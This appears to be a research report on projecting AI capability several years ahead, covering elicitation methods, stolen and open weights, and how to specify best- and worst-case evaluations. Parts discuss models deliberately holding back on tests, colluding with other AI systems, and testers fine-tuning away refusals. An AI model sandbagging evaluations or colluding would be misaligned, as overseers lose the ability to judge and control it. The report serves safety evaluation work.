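# Projecting the best and worst an AI system could do several years ahead

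## What a future case is and why evaluators want one

A future case is the best or worst result that someone could obtain from an AI system at a stated later date. Companies, governments and independent testers already measure what AI systems can do, and the results help them decide how closely to guard a system, who may use it and whether to release it. Those decisions often stay in effect after the measurements are out of date. A system released this year may still be running on other people's machines in three years, and by then its users may have learned to get much more out of it. A future-case evaluation is an attempt to estimate in advance how much more they could get.

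### Models, weights and elicitation

Most of these systems are large language models, programs that take in text, and often images, and produce text, code or commands to other software. A model's behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts its training data well. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model and modify it. Training takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Researchers call this number training compute and use it to compare the effort that went into different models. After the main training run, developers usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on smaller, selected data so that it follows instructions or refuses dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model further.

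Evaluators commonly measure a model with a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score depends partly on how the tester used the model, because the same model can fail a task when given a plain prompt and pass it when given tools, time and a second try. Testing practice varies a lot. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025), which draws on the designs of many existing tests, lists prompting techniques among the elements that some tests have and others lack.

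Elicitation means getting a model to show what it can do. In its guidelines, METR (2024), a research group that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, recommends at least some fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and acting independently. It says testers should then add their best scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The scaffold should at least let the model reason in writing, run commands on a computer and see the output, and keep working on tasks too long for it to read at once. METR presents these guidelines as informed guesswork and had not yet run a full evaluation that followed them.

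Scaffolds range from simple to elaborate. One that METR (2024) used in an experiment had a short opening prompt and two tools, for running Bash commands and Python code. Another added browsing, file editing, vision and structured reasoning, and at every step generated eight possible actions and took the one that a second model rated highest. That second model was a fine-tuned version of the first, trained on 8,947 human ratings of actions. An engineer can build all of this long after a model's original training has ended, so the model's abilities are not fixed at that point.

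*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a paper from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, divides a capability evaluation into four steps. First, the tester picks a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model plants in a company's code each month. Second, the tester picks a proxy task that resembles the dangerous one or contains easier parts of it. Third, the tester elicits the model's best performance on the proxy task, and fourth, extrapolates from that performance to the measure of harm. The result should be an upper bound on the harm the model will do in a particular deployment setting. If the setting changes because users have better methods than the testers had, the bound may no longer hold.

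Passing a test is strong evidence that a model can do something, but failing is much weaker evidence that it can't, because nobody can try every prompt. Anyone who concludes from a failure that a model is incapable is assuming that the testers tried as hard as later users will. Testers can compensate by giving themselves an advantage over ordinary users, such as using a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse requests, or fine-tuning it for the task.

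### Elicitation modes

Evaluators also choose what kind of result to look for. In a worst-case search, better known as red teaming, they look for the most harmful behaviour they can provoke. In best-case elicitation, the usual choice for capability tests, they look for the highest performance they can get. In neutral elicitation, they make very little effort to draw anything out, so the results show roughly what an ordinary user would see.

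Evaluators can run all of these today. Two more exotic modes come from Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. One is self-elicitation, where the model draws out its own abilities without a human working out how. The other is the future case, which is the best and worst that people could get a model to do some number of years from now. Nobody can use the future case as a test because the methods it involves do not exist yet, but people can still study it.

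Evaluators have no common scale for elicitation pressure, or how hard they push a system, and it may be impossible to construct one. Such a scale could be based on the computing power they use for fine-tuning or for searching for good prompts. It would let them compare results across methods and perhaps extrapolate to stronger ones. The lack of a scale is a handicap for a future case, because the case concerns more elicitation pressure than anyone can apply now.

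In this report, the best case is the highest performance anyone could obtain on a task with the means allowed, and the worst case is the most harmful behaviour or use anyone could obtain with those means. CSET's *AI Safety Evaluations*, an explainer for policymakers, mentions best- and worst-case scenarios in the everyday sense of how AI might turn out for society. For a dangerous task such as writing malware, the two cases can coincide, because the highest score is also the most harmful result. They differ when the harm comes from what a model tends to do unasked. *Thinking About Propensity Evaluations* separates tests of such tendencies from tests of ability, partly because they need different elicitation modes. The main argument for studying future cases is about people using a model's abilities to do harm.

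### The stolen model

The argument starts with a developer who tests a finished model with the best elicitation available and finds that it doesn't look very dangerous. Strong security is expensive and gets in the way of research, so the developer protects the weights only as well as the result seems to warrant. A hostile state (North Korea is the usual example) copies them almost at once. At first the theft does little harm, because the thieves can get no more out of the model than the developer could. Two years later, methods for using models have improved so much that the same weights are capable of serious harm. The developer would have guarded the model far more closely if the original test had shown that danger.

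The security decision in this story is wrong even if every measurement was correct and the testers found everything anyone could have found at the time. The test covered only the first day of the two years the decision had to hold.

Redwood Research's account of elicitation helps show why theft of a model matters so much. A red team can stand in for an adversary if it is at least as capable. A hundred full-time contractors probably outnumber the lone terrorists who might misuse a model, and are probably more skilled. But no developer can hire a team to stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community" over the coming years, and a thief can use whatever that community publishes. Redwood suggests either forecasting the improvements or monitoring them and repeating the evaluation as methods advance. Repeating the evaluation works as long as the model stays on the developer's own secure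 servers, where the developer can respond to a dangerous rise in ability. After a theft, the developer can still retest its own copy but has no control over the thief's. That leaves forecasting, which must be done before the theft to help prevent it.

### Whether testers already get close to the maximum

There is a serious case that later methods will add little, in which case the argument fails. On this view, good testers already bring out nearly everything a system can do, and people overstate how hard it is to find the right prompt, given how well fine-tuning works.

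Its supporters want an expert in the dangerous field and an expert in language models to write a training set of worked solutions together. These solutions include tool use and lay out the reasoning in a form that suits the model. The experts then fine-tune the model on them, let it attempt each test task several times, and count the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. Meanwhile, the company monitors how its customers use the model.

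Supporters see three ways in which this could still miss a danger, and they think each of them unlikely:

- The company keeps the weights private, and customers find a far better way to misuse the model than the testers did. That would take a great deal of trial and error, and the company would probably catch them at it.
- The weights are public, and outsiders improve scaffolds so much that an open model overtakes what testers measured in the stronger private ones. The improvement would have to exceed the gap between private and open models, which is a lot to ask on top of careful fine-tuning. Supporters admit that this answer weakens if the best models are themselves open.
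- The model works out at the first attempt how to draw out its own dangerous abilities, having held back when testers trained it to show them. Supporters doubt that a model which has mostly learned to predict the next word would get that good at self-elicitation before humans had found the same abilities in the usual ways.

The last of these answers is from early 2024 and is now dated. Developers have since relied much more on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earned a high score. Models trained this way have had plenty of practice at working out for themselves how to reach a result.

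The experimental evidence gives the optimists some support. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues fine-tuned models to show an ability only when the prompt contained a password, so the experimenters knew the ability was there. Simple prompting often fails to bring out everything a model can do, but fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was enough to unlock the hidden ability, even on tasks outside the demonstrations. Reinforcement learning was less reliable, and its success varied with how well the model performed while locked. *The Elicitation Game* extended this work using a technique called circuit-breaking to make models resist elicitation more strongly, so recovery in the earlier experiment may have been easy partly because of how the lock was made. Neither experiment closely matches the case of the stolen model, because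 both tested whether a deliberately hidden ability could be recovered, not what a model could do with tools that nobody has invented yet.

Fine-tuning may also fail to show the best a model can do. *Fine-tuning is not sufficient for capability elicitation* describes training GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to play chess. The results depended heavily on how the prompt laid out the game so far, even though the information was the same. The post concludes that one fine-tuned score is very weak evidence of the best that many people could reach by trying different formats in parallel. Commenters thought the title was overstated. One suspected that OpenAI's fine-tuning service adjusts only a small add-on to the model, in which case the experiment may show the weakness of light fine-tuning rather than of fine-tuning in general. Redwood worries that a model may do better with inhuman strategies of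 its own than by imitating human demonstrations, which are what a training set written by experts contains. Even so, fine-tuning is a much better test than prompting alone. Hubinger, in *When can we trust model evaluations?*, thinks that watching a model's behaviour is probably good enough for judging its capabilities, but regards tests without fine-tuning as easy to game.

The optimists' first two answers don't cover stolen weights. A thief works in private, so no company is watching the trial and error, and the stolen model may be the strongest in existence at the time, so it has no gap to make up. Those who make the theft argument grant that testers can keep pace with misuse by customers and with self-elicitation. The two sides still disagree about how elicitation will improve over time. The optimists expect progress to slow soon enough for a large safety margin to cover it, though they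 aren't sure. The other side fears that a single new technique could be worth several factors of ten in training compute and make old test results useless. Their main hope is to project elicitation a few years ahead, which they expect to be hard to do without being wildly conservative.

The optimists seem right about the day of the test, but their case seems much weaker for the years after it. The fine-tuning experiments all used the methods available at the time, so they cannot show how far later methods will go.

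### Open weights and slow defences

Developers can lose control of a model by publishing its weights as well as through theft. Many publish weights on purpose, and they cannot recall them once people have downloaded them. If scaffolds or training methods then improve radically, the published model becomes more dangerous even though the original file hasn't changed. The case for looking ahead is arguably stronger here than for theft, because a theft may never happen, while a developer who publishes weights knows that other people will work on them for years.

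This also matters for anyone who wants a firm limit on what models may do. If a cheap new technique pushed a published model over the limit, persuading everyone with a copy to delete it would be far harder than halting a training run halfway. Developers' safety frameworks mostly treat a worrying test result as a signal to add precautions, which is more workable because people can keep improving precautions as elicitation improves. A company can change the filter on its own chatbot in days, but replacing the old software in a country's hospitals, or building the capacity to make a new vaccine, takes years. Whoever has to start that work needs an estimate of the danger at the time it will be finished.

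### One model or the whole frontier

So far the question has been about one set of weights. In this fixed-model case, the model stays as it was on the day somebody stole or published it, and only the methods of using it improve, including any further fine-tuning. The frontier case is about the strongest systems that will exist at the stated date, most of which nobody has trained yet. A company deciding how well to secure its newest model needs the fixed-model case. A government deciding which defences to start building needs both, since an attacker in three years may have a much better model than today's.

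Forecasters can easily confuse what a stolen model could do in several years with what frontier models will be able to do by then. New models benefit from new training runs with more compute and better data, but a stolen file does not. A forecaster who applies the full rate of AI progress to the stolen model will overstate its danger, and one who considers only better scaffolds will understate what the frontier can do.

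In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) similarly distinguish evaluating existing models from forecasting future ones. They argue that regulators should make developers state and defend the assumptions behind both. These include the assumptions that the testers have considered all the serious threats, that the proxy tasks are valid stand-ins for the dangerous ones, and that elicitation was adequate. They think many of these assumptions cannot be well justified at present.

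The worst case is also different from slow progress. Forecasters usually give a range of projections, from slow progress to fast, and each has its own best and worst case. If a model failed every test of breaking into a company's network, its worst case three years later may be hardly worse than what the testers saw under the slow projection, while under the fast one the same weights might carry out the whole attack. Faster progress also improves the best case, because a model that can find a way into a network can find it for the network's owner. An estimate of "the worst case in 2029" therefore means little until the forecaster says how fast the methods improve.

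## How to specify the case before projecting it

A forecaster has to estimate the pace of progress, but someone first has to choose what the estimate is about. Two people who choose differently can give very different answers without disagreeing about AI at all. A usable specification answers six questions:

1. Which system: one set of weights, or the strongest systems of the day?
2. Which date?
3. Which actor, and with what access to the system?
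4. What budget?
5. Which task, and what score?
6. Best case or worst case?

An example shows how much depends on the answers. Suppose a company is about to publish a language model's weights in January 2027. Its board wants to know how good the model could become at software work by January 2030 in the hands of someone with $1 million to spend.

### The system and the date

The board needs the fixed-model case because it can't undo the release. A government planning its defences would also need the frontier case, which is harder to project because forecasters can't examine the systems yet. If the question doesn't specify the case, one forecaster may picture the 2027 file and another whatever the company sells under the same name in 2030.

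Naming the model doesn't fully specify the case, because people usually test an agent, which *Messier* (2026), a collection of agent test results, defines as a model paired with a scaffold. Sometimes the scaffold accounts for nearly all of the agent's score. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents fetch data from an unreliable source. The scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicate rows and put together the final submission. Agents built on Kimi and Claude both averaged 97.5 points out of 100, and a rule-based program with no language model averaged 96.8.

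By 2030 an actor could put a much stronger model inside the old model's scaffold, and the score would then mostly reflect the newer model. The board's question therefore needs a rule about help from other models. One sensible rule is that they may help with preparation, for instance by writing training examples or scaffold code, but may not work on the test tasks.

The date should match how long the decision will last. A nearby date is easier to project to, while a later one covers more of the period in which the weights can do harm. Published weights can be used indefinitely, so January 2030 is a compromise. Phrases like "in a few years" are much too vague. If scores doubled every six months, forecasts for January and December 2030 would differ by more than a factor of three. The specification should also say whether the actor must finish by the date or can start then, since preparing a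 model can take months.

Many forecasts fix a level of ability and estimate when AI will reach it. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026), an audit of public forecasting data, lists three things such a forecast needs: an exact target, a progression axis (the quantity that progress is plotted against, such as training compute) and a rule for when a system has crossed the threshold. A future case fixes the date and estimates the level, so it doesn't need the threshold rule until someone wants to base a decision on the case.

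### The actor and the budget

AI developers are often vague about which attackers they have in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies. Some policies used labels such as "well-resourced" without explaining them, and others described no attacker. The company Magic was unusually exact, describing an attacker with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months, and $1 million of compute.

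Zhang argues that two laboratories with different attackers in mind can seem to measure the same risk when they are measuring different ones. Zhang proposes stating six attributes of the attacker before testing: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Two actors who both look "moderately capable" can need quite different tests. A lone microbiologist with little money already has the knowledge and would mainly want help with planning, whereas a small criminal group with good technical skills would want the model to fill gaps in the group's knowledge of a target.

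The choice of a weak or a strong actor also determines how hard testers should push. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) accepts limited elicitation when the assumed attacker is unsophisticated and asks for a more thorough search when the attacker is skilled. A weak actor is the realistic choice for many crimes. For open weights, though, the argument for a strong one is better. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, distinguish four kinds of actor:

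- ordinary users, who leave the weights alone and rely on existing tools and published tricks
- skilled developers, who can fine-tune on a single machine
- professional teams, who can retrain the whole model and build agents around it
- well-resourced actors, whose expertise and computing are comparable to a developer's

A professional team can strip out a model's safeguards and publish the result for anyone, including ordinary users, to download. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to assess what a well-resourced actor could extract from the weights, rather than the model as released.

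An actor's access to a model can matter as much as their skill. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss conducted before the company published its weights. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the release version scored zero because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained the model not to refuse and trained it further on biology with a web browser, it scored above the human expert baseline. Either result could be the right answer to a question that leaves out whether the actor can fine-tune the model.

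Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had a compute budget of at least $1 million but could not train a comparable model from scratch. A projection for a fixed model needs some upper limit like this on the attacker's resources. An attacker with unlimited money would train a new model, and the projection would then be about frontier models instead of the old weights.

A budget of $1 million may cover a typical improvement to a model that cost $100 million to train. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveyed techniques for improving models after training and found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. Developers have since begun spending heavily on reinforcement learning, so the best methods of 2030 may well cost a larger share of what the original training cost.

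The budget can be set in dollars or in compute. A dollar budget shows who could afford the work, but it buys more computing each year as prices fall. A compute budget avoids that problem but gives little indication of who could pay. The specification must also state the number of attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that one version of their model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of a set of professional-level security puzzles. An attacker searching public source code in private might manage that many, but someone breaking into a live network would probably be noticed long before reaching that number.

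### The task and the score

"Software work" has to become a list of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The resulting score depends on the test as well as the model. Costa writes this as an equation, which in simplified form is:

*Y* = *h*(*θ*; *p*, *r*, *j*) + *ε*

Here *Y* is the score, *θ* is the model's underlying ability at the time, *p* is the prompt and scaffold, *r* is the resource budget, *j* is the judge (whoever or whatever grades the answers) and *ε* is random error. The function *h* depends on the benchmark and its version.

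The version of a test matters because a forecaster who joins old results to new ones could mistake part of the effect of a revision for progress. METR publishes time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that it completes with a 50% success rate. Costa compared seven systems that METR had measured with both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its test. When one system's horizon was twice another's on version 1.0, it was typically about 2.3 times as long on version 1.1. With so few systems, the true figure could be anywhere from about 2.0 to 2.6.

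Changing the scaffold causes a similar problem. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) used results from eight benchmarks and 33 scaffolds to predict how agents would perform on a full benchmark from a sample of its tasks. When the scaffold changed, predictions of the agents' ranking stayed largely accurate, but predictions of their scores got worse. A future case specifies a level of performance rather than a ranking, so a change of scaffold makes it harder to project.

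The judge can also score the wrong things. In the data-fetching benchmark, it graded the form of each submission and the agent's own account of its work, but never checked the submitted values against the correct ones. Agents' scores could rise for years because they wrote tidier reports, even if they fetched no better data.

Testers comparing two models normally hold the scaffold constant, but a future case has to let it change, because better scaffolds are a large part of what is being projected. The specification should instead fix the benchmark version and the judge, cap the resources, and say what kinds of scaffold and training the actor may use. It should also record the set-up behind today's score, because otherwise nobody can tell how much of a later gain came from better methods and how much from more resources. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) notes that test settings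 often differ from the way people use AI products, so even a careful benchmark score may be a poor guide to performance at work.

Evaluators already have templates for much of this. *Eval Factsheets* (2025) covers who made a test and when, what it measures, its data, its procedure and its reliability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* includes the model's version, means of access, tools and inference budget, meaning how much text or how many queries the model may use during the test. Both templates describe tests that somebody can run now, so a forecaster has to add the future date and the actor.

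The tasks also need to be hard enough that scores can keep rising throughout the projection period. If a system could get full marks by 2028, the score couldn't measure any improvement over the following two years.

### Best case, worst case and the formula

"Worst case" has an older meaning in computing. *AI Evaluation* (2014) uses it for a system's lowest result over a set of problems, but the worst case in a future-case evaluation often involves a very high score.

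With the other choices settled, the future best case for a model *M*, a date *T* and a budget *B* is:

best case(*M*, *T*, *B*) = the maximum of *S*(*M*, *e*) over all methods *e* in *E*(*T*) with cost(*e*) ≤ *B*

A method *e* is a complete way of using the model, including the prompts, scaffold, further training and number of attempts. *E*(*T*) is the set of all methods available to the actor by date *T*. *S* is the average score on the chosen tasks, so one lucky run doesn't count. For the worst case, harm takes the place of score:

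worst case(*M*, *T*, *B*) = the maximum of *H*(*M*, *e*) over all methods *e* in *E*(*T*) with cost(*e*) ≤ *B*

*H* needs a unit, such as money lost or networks disabled. In the frontier case, the maximum also runs over every model the actor could use by *T*, and the cost includes getting access to the model.

A larger budget can never lower the maximum for either the best or the worst case. A later date can't lower the best case either, as long as the old methods remain available within the same budget. The worst case can become less severe over time if defences improve, so the specification has to include which year's defences the attacker will face.

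The best case is the highest score that the methods in *E*(*T*) could reach within the budget, whether or not anyone has reached it by *T*. People will have tried only some of those methods, so the highest score obtained within the budget may be lower. The gap could be wide for an old model, since few people will spend $1 million on three-year-old weights when better ones are available. A published record could also be higher than the best case, if whoever set it spent $20 million. Similarly, a year without attacks doesn't show that the worst case was mild, because the people who could have carried one out may not have wanted to.

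Even a test of the present-day worst case covers only some of the methods an attacker could use. Wallace and colleagues mention several they did not fully explore, including more elaborate scaffolds, specialised security software and additional pre-training. Their result is therefore a lower bound on what an attacker with the same means could have achieved at the time.

### The example written out

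The board's vague question would be "How good at programming could our model get in a few years?" A usable version for the fixed model is:

> Starting from the weights published in January 2027, what is the longest 50% time horizon that a professional team with $1 million could obtain by 31 January 2030 on version 1 of a private set of software tasks?

The specification adds these conditions, all of them hypothetical:

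- The tasks take experienced engineers between one hour and one year.
- The team has six months to prepare the model. It may fine-tune the weights and build any scaffold, but no other model may work on the test tasks.
- The $1 million covers computing, data and fees at the prices of the day, including failed experiments, but not the team's pay.
- The system submits one answer per task, and hidden tests written in 2027 decide whether it passes.
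- With the same budget and the best methods of January 2027, the model's time horizon is 16 hours, or two working days.

For the frontier, the vague version is "How good will AI be at programming in 2030?" The usable one is:

> What is the longest 50% time horizon the same team could obtain by 31 January 2030, with the same money, tasks and judge, using any models it can download or pay to use by then?

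This version excludes stolen models and models that companies haven't released. A government worried about hostile states might want to include both.

Either question becomes a worst case if the board replaces the time horizon with a measure of harm, such as how many of 50 realistic copies of company networks with 2027 defences the team could disable before the defenders stopped it. The frontier answer can't be lower than the fixed-model one, because the 2027 weights will still be available to download. But the gap may be smaller for harm than for ordinary software work, because the team can train the refusals out of the old model, while a company that runs a newer one on its own servers can refuse requests and close accounts.

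## Projecting what an existing model could do with later methods

The board wants to know how far a team with $1 million could extend its model's 16-hour time horizon by January 2030. People have been improving finished models for years, so there is decent evidence on how large a single improvement can be, but much less on how fast improvements add up.

### How old weights gain ability

Some methods don't change the model's weights. A better prompt may include solved examples or an instruction to reason step by step. Tools let the model search the web or run code, and a scaffold can split a long job into parts or restart a stalled agent with a summary of its progress. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, a guide from the UK government's AI Security Institute, adds two more methods: generating several answers and choosing the best, and having copies of a model criticise each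 other's work.

Other methods produce a modified copy of the weights. A team can fine-tune the original file on demonstrations or train it with reinforcement learning.

A team can also use more computing time on each answer by having the model write out longer reasoning or make repeated attempts. METR (2026) proposes measuring the returns with an "expenditure horizon", the sum of money at which human and AI effort achieve the same progress on a task. Testers plot an agent's score against the cost of running it, then estimate how much progress the same money would buy if spent on human labour. Falling prices alone would let the board's hypothetical team afford more attempts in 2030 than in 2027.

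How much later methods can improve an existing model depends partly on whether later training creates new abilities or only brings out old ones. *EvoLM* (2025) cites one study in which reinforcement learning amplified behaviours that models had learned in their original training, and another that questions whether it produces fundamentally new reasoning patterns. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) interprets its own experiments similarly, suggesting that later training helps a model write down useful context for itself but draws on abilities it already had.

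If that's right, the original training limits what later methods can get out of a model. That limit could still be far above today's score, because an ability that shows up once in a thousand attempts is of little use until later training makes it reliable. Missing knowledge is a weaker limit, since a team can supply it through web search or further training. In October 2026, UK AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open-weight protein models worked as a safeguard, but that the safeguard would not necessarily survive fine-tuning.

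### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten extra points on a maths test and ten on a coding test may be very different achievements. Davidson and colleagues dealt with this in 2023 by converting gains into training compute. The compute-equivalent gain of an enhancement is the factor by which training compute would have to grow to bring the same benefit. They define it in four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
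2. Measure the score *p*\* of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
3. Estimate the compute *C*′ that a model would need to reach *p*\* without the enhancement.
4. Divide *C*′ by *C*.

"AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining" is based on published results rather than new experiments, and those results often gave only a lower limit on how much a method helped. For example, a model with 6 billion weights beat one with 175 billion on school maths problems when a second model, called a verifier, picked the best of 100 attempts. The larger model had taken about 26 times as much compute to train, so the verifier helped more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

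Where there was no suitable pair of models to compare, researchers sometimes assumed that multiplying compute by a given factor always adds the same number of points. If multiplying compute by *R* adds *D* points, an enhancement that adds *d* points has a gain of *R*^(*d*/*D*). In one maths experiment, using 200 times the compute added 20 points and a better way of training the verifier added 8, so the gain was 200^(8/20), or about 8.

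Most of the enhancements they surveyed came out above 5, and many above 20. These are some of them:

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | Computing per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning to use a calculator, search engine and other tools (Toolformer) | over 20 on facts, maths and dates; none on translation | unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning (chain of thought) | about 9 or more on several tests | up to 10 times |
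| An agent that searches through possible actions (LATS) | over 10 on a coding test | about 80 times |
| A verifier choosing among 100 answers | over 26 on a maths test | 200 times |
| Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text (Minerva) | about 5 on science tests; over 67 on hard maths | unchanged |

These figures are now dated, and they were rough even in 2023. Researchers tend to publish the tests on which their method does best. Scores on some tests also barely rise with extra training compute, which makes any other improvement look enormous. For Minerva combined with majority voting (taking the most common of many answers), the fixed-points assumption gave a gain of 1.2 million on one maths test. Davidson and colleagues thought some of these estimates implausible. The measure also fails when the bare model can't do the task at all, as with many agent tasks.

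UK AISI describes the benefit of elicitation as comparable to that of using 5 to 20 times the training compute. This range probably comes from the 2023 survey, whose headline figures are very close to it, so it shouldn't count as a second measurement.

Two of the survey's observations matter a lot for old weights. First, larger models often benefited more from an enhancement than smaller ones, so a method developed for the giant models of 2030 may do less for a 2027 model. Second, training a small model on detailed explanations written by a stronger one had a gain of about 10, but Davidson and colleagues pointed out that this can't improve the largest models, which have no better teacher. By 2030 the board's model will have plenty of better teachers, and the rules of the example allow other models to write training examples, so the team could use this method.

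### What reasoning training added

Since 2023, the biggest change to finished models has been reasoning training, which uses reinforcement learning and examples of good reasoning to teach a model to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*, published in August 2025, estimates how much extra training compute would have given the same improvement. The research group fitted an S-shaped curve relating training compute to test scores for a family of OpenAI models. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o would by this estimate have needed about 9 times as much training compute to match o1, its probable successor with reasoning training.

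Across several tests and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1 to 100, with a central value of around 10. For Anthropic's Claude models, training and longer thinking each contributed about half of the gain, or a factor of a little over 3 each, since the two multiply. The longer thinking was expensive because it made Claude 3.7 Sonnet produce 10 to 20 times as much text.

About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Scores improved most in mathematics and programming, probably because a computer can check the answers, which provides a clear signal for training. Scores barely improved in working out where a photograph was taken and in writing fiction.

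The estimate is uncertain because Epoch AI had to guess which ordinary model each reasoning model was built from, and improvements in the original training may have distorted the curve. I would treat the figure of 10 as only a rough estimate. It's still the best evidence that one new training method can greatly improve even models that their developers had already tuned well.

### Re-testing old models

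The most direct way to study the question is to take models from several past years and test each with the best methods of every year since, keeping the tasks, judge and budget the same. Plotting each model's gain against the year of the method would show whether gains continue or tail off as the model ages. The testers have to keep the tasks out of later training data, or a newer method may only be reproducing leaked answers.

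METR did something close to this with GPT-4 in 2024, although over a much shorter period. The test had 195 tasks, such as programming, repairing servers and answering research questions. With the same simple scaffold, the raw pretrained model succeeded on 5% of them and OpenAI's version of June 2023 on 30%. METR then spent considerable effort on better prompts, tools and selection of actions, and raised the success rate to 38%. This 8-point gain was not statistically significant.

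The 26 points from OpenAI's later training roughly matched the gain from switching METR's best scaffold from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. Davidson and colleagues estimate that training compute grew roughly tenfold between those two generations. By this measure, OpenAI's later training had a compute-equivalent gain of about 10 on these tasks, and METR's extra 8 points were worth about 10^(8/26), or 2. This conversion is crude, and METR thought its results could be off in either direction. It had spent only a day or two on prompting the raw model, which exaggerates OpenAI's contribution. But it lacked full access to the weights, so it couldn't try stronger kinds of fine-tuning.

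A much larger gain came in computer security the same year. Google's Project Zero, a team that hunts for software flaws, built a scaffold with tools suited to that work. With it, GPT-4 Turbo's score on a test of finding vulnerabilities rose from 5% to 71%, with no change to the weights.

More recently, Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, also found large differences when testing five models with three scaffolds on general-assistant tasks that involve browsing and reading files. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 28 points higher with the best scaffold than with the worst, excluding runs spoiled by a software fault, or 14 points higher if those runs count as failures. Opus gained more from the elaborate scaffolds than the weaker Claude models did, contrary to Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. The gap for GPT-5.5, however, was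 only 6 points.

Starace also cites a forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of real software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

These comparisons show how much a poor scaffold can lower a model's score. They are weaker evidence of how much the scaffolds of 2030 could improve on a good one from 2027. In Starace's experiment, the simplest scaffold was an unmodified default with different web tools, and reasoning was switched off for every model, so a careful tester would have started from a higher score.

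Testers can also roughly project what a model could do later from a single test by sorting its failures. In its guidelines, METR distinguishes "spurious" failures, which a little training or a bug fix would remove, from "real" ones with no obvious remedy. Spurious failures include refusing a task or submitting an answer unchecked with plenty of budget left, while faulty reasoning about a hard technical concept is a real failure. Testers fix the spurious failures or simply count them as successes, and the adjusted score estimates what moderate further effort would achieve. METR recommends later checking these projections against what the agents actually managed, which would gradually show whether the sorting works.

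### Fine-tuning for the worst case

OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is the most thorough public attempt to find out, before release, the worst an open-weight model could do. Wallace and colleagues first trained the larger gpt-oss model not to refuse requests, which left its general abilities intact. They then trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in computer security, using the same tools OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

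Biology scores rose substantially, mostly because of removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. The model remained worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, even after training on examples made for that purpose. Taking the most common of many answers didn't help either. In OpenAI's own tests, the modified model beat o3, the company's best comparable model, by one point on one biology benchmark and scored lower on the rest.

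The security version hardly improved. Training on 264 puzzles raised its score on professional-level ones slightly, but within the margin of error. On simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Removing refusals could not help, because the released model had never refused these tasks. Browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Training on successful examples, sampling several possible actions and allowing repeated attempts each added at most four points.

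According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach OpenAI's "High" level in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity. A model at that level significantly increases existing risks of severe harm.

The reasons for the security failures suggest that later methods could get more out of the same weights. The model mismanaged its time, struggled with its tools, and gave up and guessed. METR's guidelines class giving up with budget to spare as spurious, meaning later work should fix it fairly easily. But OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, and the extra training did not fix these problems. Retesting the same weights with 2026 scaffolds would help settle which view is right.

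### When fine-tuning gives an upper bound

Redwood Research gives conditions for using a fine-tuned score as an upper bound on what a model can do. A model may perform below its ability on the test because of a bad habit or because it is deliberately holding back. Fine-tuning will expose this only if the model also underperforms on the training tasks and the training removes the behaviour.

The first condition is hard to meet with few examples. A developer might have ten dangerous tasks and use five for training and five for testing. If the model holds back only on collusion with other AI systems, and that task is in the test half, the training won't include the one task where the model holds back.

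The second condition is that better performance must lead to a better training score. Training on human demonstrations can fail this condition. Agents on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, check their score about eight times as often as human experts do, so teaching them to work like the experts could make them worse. Reinforcement learning can find strategies that suit the model, but only if the training explores widely enough and the grader can recognise good work.

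A model's score after fine-tuning is a fairly good upper bound on what users could get it to do when a computer can check the answers, the training tasks closely resemble the test tasks, and the testers had at least as much skill and money as the expected user. It is a poor bound for work that people struggle to judge. Even a perfect bound covers only the methods available at the time of the test, so the effect of later methods needs a separate forecast.

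### Are the gains predictable?

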